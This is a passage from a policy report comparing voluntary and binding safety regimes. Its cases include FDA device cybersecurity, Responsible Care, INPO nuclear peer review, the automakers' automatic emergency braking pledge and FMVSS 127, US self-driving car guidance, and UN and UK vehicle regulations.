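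The effect of these changes is hard to measure because applications are largely confidential, and the summaries that the FDA publishes need not describe a device's security in any detail. A fall in the number of refused applications could mean either that firms were sending better evidence or that reviewers had become less strict. It would be more useful to compare the security evidence in similar applications from before and after October 2023, and then the number of exploitable flaws in the devices themselves.

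### Authority, cost and FDA approval

All of this guidance reached firms when they applied to sell a device, so the need for FDA permission cannot by itself explain the different outcomes. The consequences of ignoring the guidance varied much more:

| Guidance | Legal basis | If a firm does not follow it | Main cost of following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 | FDA recognition under the 1997 Act | It must document and defend another process | Setting up a process that many products can share |
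| Safety cases for pumps | Nonbinding FDA guidance | It must persuade reviewers in another way | A new argument for each newly developed pump |
| Cybersecurity | Nonbinding from 2014, then section 524B | The FDA can refuse its application | Security work and updates after sale |

Firms adopted IEC 62304 without a mandate because following it could save them work. Safety cases added work, and the FDA needed the pumps' poor record to justify even recommending them. Manufacturers keep paying for security updates after a hospital has bought the device, so a firm that spent heavily on them could lose business to a cheaper rival. A statute that binds both firms reduces that disadvantage.

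Accidents only partly explain this history. The Therac-25 overdoses prompted the FDA to pay more attention to software, but IEC 62304 appeared 19 years after the last of them. The pump failures led to guidance much sooner; the FDA had thousands of reports about a single type of product and could write the guidance itself. No comparable series of deaths preceded section 524B.

Control over approval also leaves a gap, because Section 524B does not apply to applications made before March 2023. A device that the FDA had already cleared can stay on sale without a bill of materials until its manufacturer makes a change that needs a new application, and hospitals may use such devices for many years. A manufacturer with an insecure but profitable product therefore has some reason not to redesign it, even when doing so would make it safer.

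## 2000 to 2021: what studies of industry self-regulation measured

The FDA can keep a medical device off the market, but a trade association's harshest penalty for a firm that ignores its safety code is usually expulsion. Researchers have tested whether such codes change what firms do, most extensively with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry launched Responsible Care in Canada in 1985, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry had roughly halved over the previous decade. People polled did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at a careless firm also damaged the reputation of careful ones.

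Every member of the association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what firms had to organise but set no targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a firm could meet it by using less office paper. Firms assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 it had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

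Some scholars expected self-regulation to work even without sanctions, because executives would shame laggards at meetings and members would learn from one another. Others expected firms to join for the reputation and then do little. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published by Andrew King and Michael Lenox in 2000, tested these predictions on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. American plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members up to 1996.

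They first weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in that year:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

If a pesticide plant releases 60 weighted pounds and similar plants release 50, its score is 10. If it releases 51 the next year and similar plants release 45, its score falls to 6, an improvement of 4. A plant that cuts its pollution can still get a worse score if similar plants cut theirs by more.

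Large and well-known firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They concluded that the programme had probably not helped its members improve faster, and were more cautious about saying that it had slowed their improvement.

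The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members reduced their emissions faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to firms that had not joined, in which case a comparison with non-members would miss some of its benefit. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, which would make their relative performance look worse than it was.

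### Correcting for which firms joined

Firms choose whether to join a programme, and their reasons can distort any comparison between members and non-members. If a company joins because regulators have already ordered it to install filters, its emissions will fall anyway, and the programme will look more effective than it is. Companies may also join because their plants are old and they hope for advice. Their emissions will fall slowly, which makes the programme look worse than it is. The same problem affects any evaluation of the carmakers' later pledge to fit automatic braking.

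Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this distortion using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies join the programme as a whole, but pollution happens at individual plants. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, which makes a Dow plant in Louisiana more likely to be in the programme for reasons unrelated to its own emissions. The researchers used such pressures on a company's other plants to predict each plant's membership, then compared plants using those predictions.

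"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?" (2013) found that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside it. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled nearly four years of that decline. King and Lenox had earlier suggested that membership might act as insurance. A firm that could point to its membership after a spill would face less pressure from neighbours and regulators, and so have less reason to prevent one.

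The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The earlier version, which covered fewer plants, found no reduction on average, and only some of its calculations showed an increase of 7% to 9%. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also had no figures for each plant's output, so they used its number of employees instead. This was arguably better than the production ratios King and Lenox used to fill gaps in their data, because plants could report the same change differently. One whose output fell by a fifth might report a ratio of 0.8, 8 or 80.

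The method also assumes that pressure on one plant does not directly affect pollution at another. If Dow copied its cleaner New Jersey equipment in Louisiana, the programme would look better than it was, so copying cannot explain the result. But if Dow had a fixed budget for pollution control and spent it in New Jersey, less money would be left for Louisiana, and the programme would look worse than it was.

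The same two economists reached a very different result on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of 0.66, which still implied savings of $180 million a year.

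Self-interest may explain why accidents fell but pollution did not. An explosion wrecks a firm's equipment and stops its production, so a manager has good reason to use safety advice from another member. Cleaner air mostly benefits people outside the plant. If this is right, a voluntary code works best for spreading practices that firms would want anyway.

None of these results shows what would happen if every firm had to join. The corrected estimates mainly describe companies whose decision to join could have gone either way, and a firm determined to stay out might respond quite differently if required to join.

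### Adding outside certification

The industry changed the programme soon after the first study. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry's representative answered the criticism by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme "with third-party verification". The wider scheme began in 2005 and required every member to pass audits by independent firms by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with helping Responsible Care to "achieve its promise".

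Studies of the new scheme do not support that conclusion. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but they would probably have detected a large one.

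The auditors certified a firm's system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals rather than its emissions, so a firm with modest goals and tidy records could pass. Evidence on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard the audits drew on, is mixed. Two of the more careful studies found that certified plants cut pollution more than other plants did, while another found no such link.

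The programme also had less left to change. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13% of the original Responsible Care activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002. By 2002, therefore, the law required most of what the programme had originally asked companies to do. The figures do not show that legislators drew on the codes, since the industry had started the programme partly because it expected stricter regulation.

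### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

American nuclear operators built a much stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees tells its history in *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the operators, since a serious accident at one company's plant could have turned the public against all of them.

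INPO has no legal authority. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied it as a possible model for the oil industry and described how it inspects and grades plants. About 20 inspectors, many on loan from other utilities, spend two weeks at each site every two years, plus further weeks on preparation and review. INPO then grades the site from 1 to 5. Once a year INPO's president reads out every grade to the utilities' chief executives in a private room, and an executive whose plant has received a 4 must explain why on the spot. A 5 means a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s.

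The grades also affect insurance rates. The utilities' mutual insurer may look at them, and it charges well-rated sites less. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would risk losing its cover. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates and confidentiality among the reasons the system works.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", backs up INPO and can close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, whose warnings prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner submitted a plan to restart, a panel that INPO had convened condemned the plan. Several top executives lost their jobs.

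| | Responsible Care before certification | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical firms | The country's nuclear utilities, 26 in 2011 |
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | Inspectors from INPO and other utilities |
| Who learns the result | The trade association | Chief executives, the insurer and NRC inspectors |
| Cost of a bad result | Gentle pressure from other members | Higher premiums, and possible action by the NRC |

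Both industries acted after a notorious accident, and in both a firm's reputation depended on its competitors' conduct. This can explain why the programmes began, but not why INPO was so much stricter than Responsible Care. INPO had fewer members to monitor, and they competed less because electricity was under economic regulation. Most importantly, a utility could not avoid the consequences of a bad inspection by ignoring INPO. Certification later gave Responsible Care outside inspectors, but no insurer or regulator comparable to those backing INPO.

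The evidence that INPO works is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after 1979, but nearly every nuclear utility joined INPO at once, so researchers have no group of non-members for comparison. Stricter regulation may also explain part of the decline, since the presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island had called for strict government standards. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants too leniently and for depending on the industry's money.

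Secrecy makes these claims hard to check. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work, and on about 12 occasions in two years it chose not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry in confidence. INPO replied that publicity would make plant staff less candid. That is plausible, but confidentiality means the public has to trust the NRC to read the reports and act on them. The arrangement continues, and the NRC and INPO jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

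Other industries may find INPO hard to copy. Oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear operators and guard it from rivals. The American Petroleum Institute (API) also already set their standards, while lobbying on their behalf. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every operator could already achieve. The Interior Department had been adopting such standards as regulations, which made them legally binding.

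### Enforcement in 634 AI programmes

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University looked for similar sources of pressure in AI governance. Their 2021 survey covered 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, which set expectations for AI that governments could not directly enforce. They reported in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation.

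Even that figure is generous, because *Soft law 2.0*, another account of the survey, counts staff training and the appointment of an internal "champion" as enforcement mechanisms, alongside verification by outsiders. However, 54% of the programmes were recommendations or strategies, some of which may have contained little to enforce, and a company may discipline its staff without announcing it. Only 16 of the 634 were certification schemes or similar voluntary programmes.

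The survey recorded only what the documents contained, so it cannot show whether the 30% changed behaviour more than the rest. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* says that credible indirect enforcement and perceived legitimacy make such programmes more effective. It suggests that insurers, funders and journals could demand compliance, much as the nuclear insurer does.

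### Cybersecurity and privacy in Washington

Governments can supply the missing pressure themselves. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) compares two American initiatives that began as voluntary guidance at about the same time.

In 2013 President Obama ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a framework for managing cybersecurity risks. NIST published it in 2014, and Congress confirmed that year that it was voluntary. Federal agencies already had to undergo annual security audits, and in 2016 officials reorganized the audit questions around the framework's five main functions. In 2017 President Trump required agencies to use the framework and gave them 90 days to report how they were applying it. The White House budget office could question or cut the technology budget of an agency that did badly.

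The Obama administration published the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012, setting out seven rights over personal data. The administration wanted Congress to make them law and drafted a bill in 2015. Companies said the bill would stifle innovation, while consumer groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress introduced it.

Liu's explanation is that the government could bind agencies it controlled and contractors it paid, but "isn't Facebook's customer". But the cybersecurity framework also helped organisations protect themselves from intruders, which most of them wanted to do, whereas the privacy bill would have restricted how companies used their customers' data. The bill would probably have met resistance even if the government had been a large customer.

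The cybersecurity framework alone offers a better test, because the same text had different force for different organisations. Federal agencies had to follow it from 2017, and procurement rules put pressure on contractors to do so. It is still generally voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure. That fits Liu's explanation well, but the experience of Britain's defence ministry qualifies it. As a paying customer, the ministry could easily require mathematical proof from its software suppliers, yet it later gave up that requirement.

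Some states used legal protection to influence firms that the government neither paid nor controlled. Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut and Utah, among others, give a company a defence against lawsuits over stolen data if its security programme follows a recognised standard such as the NIST framework. Some later state laws on AI cite NIST's separate AI framework. Unlike the 2017 order, which a president can cancel alone, these safe harbours are statutes that only a legislature can repeal.

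## 2015 to 2026: automatic braking and self-driving cars

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent crash, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, had the power to make it compulsory, but in 2015 and 2016 it negotiated a voluntary pledge with carmakers instead. It also relied on voluntary guidance for self-driving cars. Carmakers kept their pledge, but most developers of self-driving cars ignored the guidance's main request. Europe and the UN dealt with both technologies through rules that cars must meet before they can be sold.

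### The 2016 pledge

NHTSA brokered the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation. Ten carmakers joined in September 2015. The following March, IIHS (2016) announced that 20 carmakers, representing more than 99% of the American market, had signed. They promised to fit AEB to virtually all cars and light trucks of up to 8,500 pounds by September 2022, and to heavier pickups and vans of up to 10,000 pounds by September 2025. In practice, "virtually all" meant 95% of each firm's production.

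Sixteen carmakers and two of their trade associations took part in the talks, while safety groups had a separate meeting. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, complained in an Associated Press report carried by Claims Journal (2016) that production schedules were determining the deadline. The Center for Auto Safety called the pledge unenforceable and objected that firms could keep selling automatic emergency braking as an expensive option until 2022 (*CAS Calls NHTSA-Auto Industry Secret Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Deal a Safety*, 2016).

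The performance level was low. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car travelling at 25 mph could therefore hit the vehicle in front at 15 mph and still pass. That is worth having, because the energy of a crash depends on the square of the speed:

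(15 ÷ 25)² = 0.36

The car would hit with 36% of its original energy. But if the same system slowed a car only from 60 mph to 50 mph, 69% of the energy would remain. The pledge included no tests at such speeds or with pedestrians.

Carmakers reported their progress every year. The table uses figures from NHTSA for 2017 to 2019, and then from IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Each year ends on 31 August, and the percentages are the share of lighter vehicles with qualifying AEB:

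| Year | Firms that had reached 95% | Toyota | Ford | General Motors | Fiat Chrysler, later Stellantis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | 56% | 1% | 20% | 6% |
| 2018 | 2 | 90% | 6% | 24% | 10% |
| 2019 | 4 | 92% | 65% | 29% | 10% |
| 2020 | 10 | 97% | 91% | 47% | 14% |
| 2021 | 12 | 97% | 96% | 58% | 43% |
| 2022 | 15 | over 95% | 98% | 73% | 96% |
| 2023 | 20 | over 95% | 98% | 98% | 96% |

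Across all 20 firms, the share rose from 30% in 2017 to about half in 2018 and about 90% in 2022. Firms that had reached 95% did not have to report again, so some of the later figures are carried forward from earlier years. Honda fell back to 93% in 2022 because of supply problems.

A loophole let firms meet the target for heavier vehicles by fitting AEB to 95% of all the vehicles they produced. General Motors had already done so in 2023, when only 6% of its heavier vehicles had AEB. Stellantis was the last firm to finish, in the year to August 2026.

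### The federal rule and the lawsuit

Congress ordered NHTSA in November 2021 to make AEB compulsory. The agency issued the rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, in May 2024:

| | 2016 pledge | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow down in a test at 12 or 25 mph | Avoid any contact in tests at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | Avoid any contact, in daylight and in the dark |
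| Vehicles | 95% of a firm's production | All new light vehicles |
| Deadline | September 2022, or 2025 for heavier vehicles | September 2029, or 2030 for small manufacturers |
| If a firm falls short | Bad publicity | Recalls and fines |

NHTSA explained in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that the vast majority of deaths, injuries and damage occur in crashes above 25 mph, the highest speed in the pledge's tests, and that 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. It estimated that each year the rule would save at least 362 lives, prevent 24,321 injuries and cost $354 million. Most cars would need only better software, and about 5% would need a second sensor.

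The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. It mainly objected to the ban on any contact. Only one car in NHTSA's 2023 tests had avoided contact in every scenario, and even that car failed some runs of the hardest test. Carmakers wanted the rule to allow contact at up to 6 mph, or to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. They also argued that the test results could not support the rule, because firms had designed those cars only to meet the 2016 pledge.

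NHTSA refused both requests in November 2024. It said that the successful car cost less than the average new car and that nobody had designed it to pass these tests. In a separate IIHS test at 43.5 mph, the share of vehicles that avoided the target in every run had risen from 10% to 56% in one model year. The law also lets NHTSA set standards that force firms to develop better technology. These points are a good answer to the claim that the rule was impossible, but one car that passes most of the time is weak evidence that every model can pass every time by 2029.

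The trade association sued in January 2025. It said in *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) that it supported AEB but wanted NHTSA to adopt the European standard, which allows a less severe collision in some cases. It also warned of unsafe side effects. Sudden braking for no reason would be one, and FMVSS 127 includes two tests for this kind of false activation.

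The new Trump administration asked the court to suspend the case while it reviewed the rule, and the court agreed in February 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that in preliminary tests, 2025 models still had difficulty at high speeds and in low light. Despite the word "Extends" in that title, the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA completes the change. The public has 60 days to comment.

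The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group found the decision "particularly confounding" because the same department was speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

### Whether the pledge delayed the rule

Three consumer groups petitioned NHTSA in January 2016 for a binding automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard. They argued that nobody could enforce a pledge and that its tests were too easy. When the agency did not answer, they sued, according to Public Citizen's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition*.

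NHTSA denied the petition a year after it was filed, and the pledge was one of its main reasons. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017) predicted that the pledge and consumer safety ratings together would bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule. By 2024 the agency had changed its mind, writing that voluntary measures should "supplement rather than substitute" for its standards.

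According to the refusal, rules often take six to ten years from research to full implementation. At that pace, a rule begun in January 2017 would have taken full effect between 2023 and 2027. The actual deadline is 2029 and may become 2031, so the refusal could have delayed the rule by two to eight years.

But the history of the heavy-truck rule suggests that the pledge was not the main cause of the delay. NHTSA agreed in October 2015 to start work on an AEB rule for heavy trucks, which had no comparable pledge, yet it did not propose the rule until June 2023, within weeks of its proposal for cars. A rule for cars might have taken just as long if NHTSA had granted the petition, especially as President Trump took office two days after the refusal and set about cutting regulation. A rule issued in 2017 would also probably have been weaker, because the technology was less mature.

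The evidence that the pledge put AEB into cars sooner is better, though it is still hard to separate the pledge's effect from other causes. AEB was already spreading. MITRE's *2021 Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance (ADAS) Systems* (2022), which uses data that carmakers share with the government, found it on 5% of 2015 models and 14% of 2016 models, most of which firms had designed before the pledge. IIHS and NHTSA were also rewarding AEB in their safety ratings. But ratings alone would not explain why so many of the slowest firms finished just in time for the deadline. Stellantis went from 43% to 96% in the year before the deadline year, and General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche all rose from about 70% or 75% to at least 96% in the final year.

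NHTSA estimated in 2016 that the pledge would make AEB standard three years sooner than a rule could. IIHS calculated that those three years would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. These were forecasts, but AEB does prevent crashes. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* puts its effectiveness at 46% for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023. Pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle by only 9%.

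The pledge therefore probably brought basic AEB to millions of cars earlier, but did little to prevent high-speed crashes or protect pedestrians. It also let carmakers oppose the later rule by saying that existing cars met the standard everyone had agreed to in 2016.

### American guidance on self-driving cars

In its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, published in September 2016, NHTSA asked companies to send it a safety assessment covering 15 topics, including how the car detects objects, what it does when the system fails, cybersecurity, privacy and ethics. Officials suggested they might later make the assessment compulsory. NHTSA called the policy "the right tool at the right time" when it refused the AEB petition.

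In September 2017, eight months into the Trump administration, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) replaced its 2016 Federal Automated Vehicles Policy with *A Vision for Safety*. The new guidance had 12 elements and dropped privacy, ethics, and registration and certification. The more important change was that NHTSA now encouraged companies to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment" rather than submit an assessment to the agency. NHTSA said it could not compel companies to publish one, and it would not approve those they did publish.

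In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Uber had not published a self-assessment. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, reported in November 2019 that only 16 companies had published one. About 60 companies had permits to test in California alone. The assessments varied greatly in detail, and critics compared many of them to marketing brochures. The board recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate the assessments, but the agency kept them voluntary.

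In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It did not need a new vehicle standard to do this, because it can already demand information from manufacturers when it looks for defects. The order initially gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes, and NHTSA extended that to five days in 2025. Companies that violate the order can be penalized. In 2024, the self-driving company Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million because its reports on a crash in San Francisco had left out that its car dragged a pedestrian.

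Crash reports cover harm that has already happened. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House in 2026, would also require a safety case, the structured argument that Britain's defence ministry and the FDA had already used. Its value would depend largely on whether NHTSA had the staff to read it and the power to reject it. The bill would also raise the number of vehicles each company may sell without meeting existing federal standards from 2,500 to 90,000 a year. Meanwhile, NHTSA has been removing obstacles to automated cars. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a proposal to let highly automated cars do without a brake pedal.

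### Harm without a malfunction

The Tempe crash illustrates a hazard that ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, leaves out. No component broke, and the software largely did what its designers had specified. Uber's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, and the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path. The designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted AEB while its own system was driving, and the person behind the wheel was not watching the road.

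ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers danger from systems that have no fault. ISO published it as a full standard in 2022 and calls its subject the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Such danger can come from an incomplete specification (as in Tempe), the limits of a sensor or algorithm, or misuse that the designers should have foreseen.

Engineers following ISO 21448 first look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the system. For example, low sun might blind a camera so that the car fails to detect a white lorry. The engineers estimate the risk and then reduce it, perhaps by adding radar or by preventing the system from operating in low sun. They test the revised system in that situation and keep looking for dangerous situations nobody has thought of. They aim to make both known and unknown dangerous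 situations rare enough.

The unknown ones are the hard part. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars kill fewer than one person per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at random, the cars must cover about 300 million miles without a single one:

3 ÷ (1 ÷ 100,000,000) = 300,000,000

The 3 comes from requiring that a fleet with exactly the maximum acceptable death rate have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. A major software update could make much of the mileage irrelevant, so companies also need simulation, track tests and analysis. ISO 21448 requires companies to set and justify their own target. A later document, ISO/PAS 8800, addresses the further problems that machine learning adds.

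UL 4600 sets out how companies should bring this evidence together. The American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories published it in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and gives long lists of topics for the case to cover, such as unusual road users, maintenance mistakes and flaws in training data. Some items are mandatory, but a company may leave out others if it explains why they do not apply.

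The standard requires an independent assessment, and the company must keep checking its claims after the cars are on the road, but there is no pass mark for driving performance. If the company assumes in its safety case that the car fails to notice a pedestrian no more than once in a million encounters, it must measure how often this happens and revise the case if the assumption is wrong. This answers part of Nancy Leveson's criticism of safety cases, because evidence from the road can contradict a convincing argument. But the company chooses the assessor, and no federal rule in the United States requires it to use UL 4600.

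### Binding rules at the UN and in Britain

Most large car markets outside North America and China use a 1958 UN agreement under which countries write common vehicle regulations and recognise each other's approvals. The United States is not a party. The UN regulations bind manufacturers when a participating country or the EU applies them.

UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, came into force in January 2021. A manufacturer must show an approval authority that it has an adequate system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, and receives a certificate that it must renew every three years. The authority then examines how the manufacturer applied the system to each type of vehicle. The EU made this compulsory for new types in July 2022 and for all new cars two years later. Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU in 2024 because it did not want to pay for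 the redesign needed to comply.

Regulation 155 does not require manufacturers to follow ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's voluntary cybersecurity standard. But the UN's guidance on interpreting the regulation refers to the standard repeatedly, and a manufacturer that uses it can more easily show the authority that it complies. A voluntary standard can thus gain much of the force of law within a few years of publication.

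Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, which lets a driver stop watching the road on a motorway until the car signals the driver to take over. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. Besides passing tests, the manufacturer has to show the approval authority how it dealt with hazards from faults, which ISO 26262 covers, and from normal operation, which ISO 21448 covers. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under the regulation from Germany's authority in December 2021.

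A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving in general. In January 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles approved the draft and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote due that June. The draft requires a safety management system, a safety case, tests, and monitoring after sale. The working party prepared parallel texts for the 1958 agreement and for a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. Under the 1998 agreement, countries that vote for a text must begin their own process for adopting it, but that process does not have to end in a binding rule.

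Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. A car needs authorisation before it can legally drive itself, and a named company takes responsibility for how it drives. If that company hides safety information or gives false information, it commits a crime, and so may its senior managers. The government plans to bring the full system into operation in the second half of 2027, and until then the Act's main duties have little practical effect on companies.

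### Type approval and self-certification

These rules all rely on approval from someone other than the manufacturer. Under type approval, an authority examines a representative vehicle and the manufacturer's documents, and the manufacturer cannot sell that type until the authority issues a certificate. Under American self-certification, the manufacturer instead declares that its vehicles meet every federal standard. NHTSA may buy a car and test it later, and it can order a recall if it finds a violation or a dangerous defect.

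The difference matters most for new technology. If no federal standard covers a lane-keeping system, an American manufacturer has nothing to certify and can start selling it. NHTSA then has to write a standard or prove a defect while the system is on the road. A European manufacturer has to persuade an authority before selling, so even a vague requirement gives it a reason to produce good evidence. The authority can also judge a safety argument or a development process, whereas American standards have to rest on objective tests.

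Legal challenges further delay American rules. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, attribute NHTSA's early retreat from rulemaking partly to heavy defeats in court. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely given up writing rules and was recalling defective vehicles instead. A recall can correct a particular defect, but it does not set a design requirement for other manufacturers.

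An advantage of self-certification is that manufacturers can introduce a useful feature without waiting for a committee to describe it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) defends the American system as supporting both safety and innovation. Manufacturers can also cheat type approval. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed it in Europe with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted.

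Automatic braking rules show a trade-off between acting quickly and setting a strict standard. The EU required AEB on new types of car from July 2022, two months before the main deadline in the American pledge, and on every new car from July 2024. It extended the requirement for pedestrian and cyclist detection to all new cars in July 2026. But the UN regulation behind these rules requires a car to avoid a stationary vehicle completely only at speeds of up to about 25 mph, while the American standard, FMVSS 127, requires this at up to 62 mph. American carmakers asked NHTSA to adopt the European approach because they could already meet its requirements.

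## 2017 to 2026: assurance guidance for machine learning in cars and medical devices

Many cars recognise pedestrians with machine learning. Engineers give a program a large set of labelled pictures, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Nobody writes the rules that the resulting model follows, so a reviewer cannot check them line by line. Universities, standards committees and medical regulators have written guidance for such models since 2019. Most of it is still voluntary, but one idea, approving changes to a medical device in advance, went from discussion paper to US statute in under four years.

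### Why the older standards fit badly

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 expect engineers to specify what software must do, write it, and then check it against the specification. That suits a program that averages two wind-speed readings, but not a pedestrian detector, because nobody can completely define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) calls the difference between what people want from such a component and what they can write down a "semantic gap". Developers use example pictures in place of the missing specification. This works well in common situations, but many accidents happen in rare ones, which few of the pictures show.

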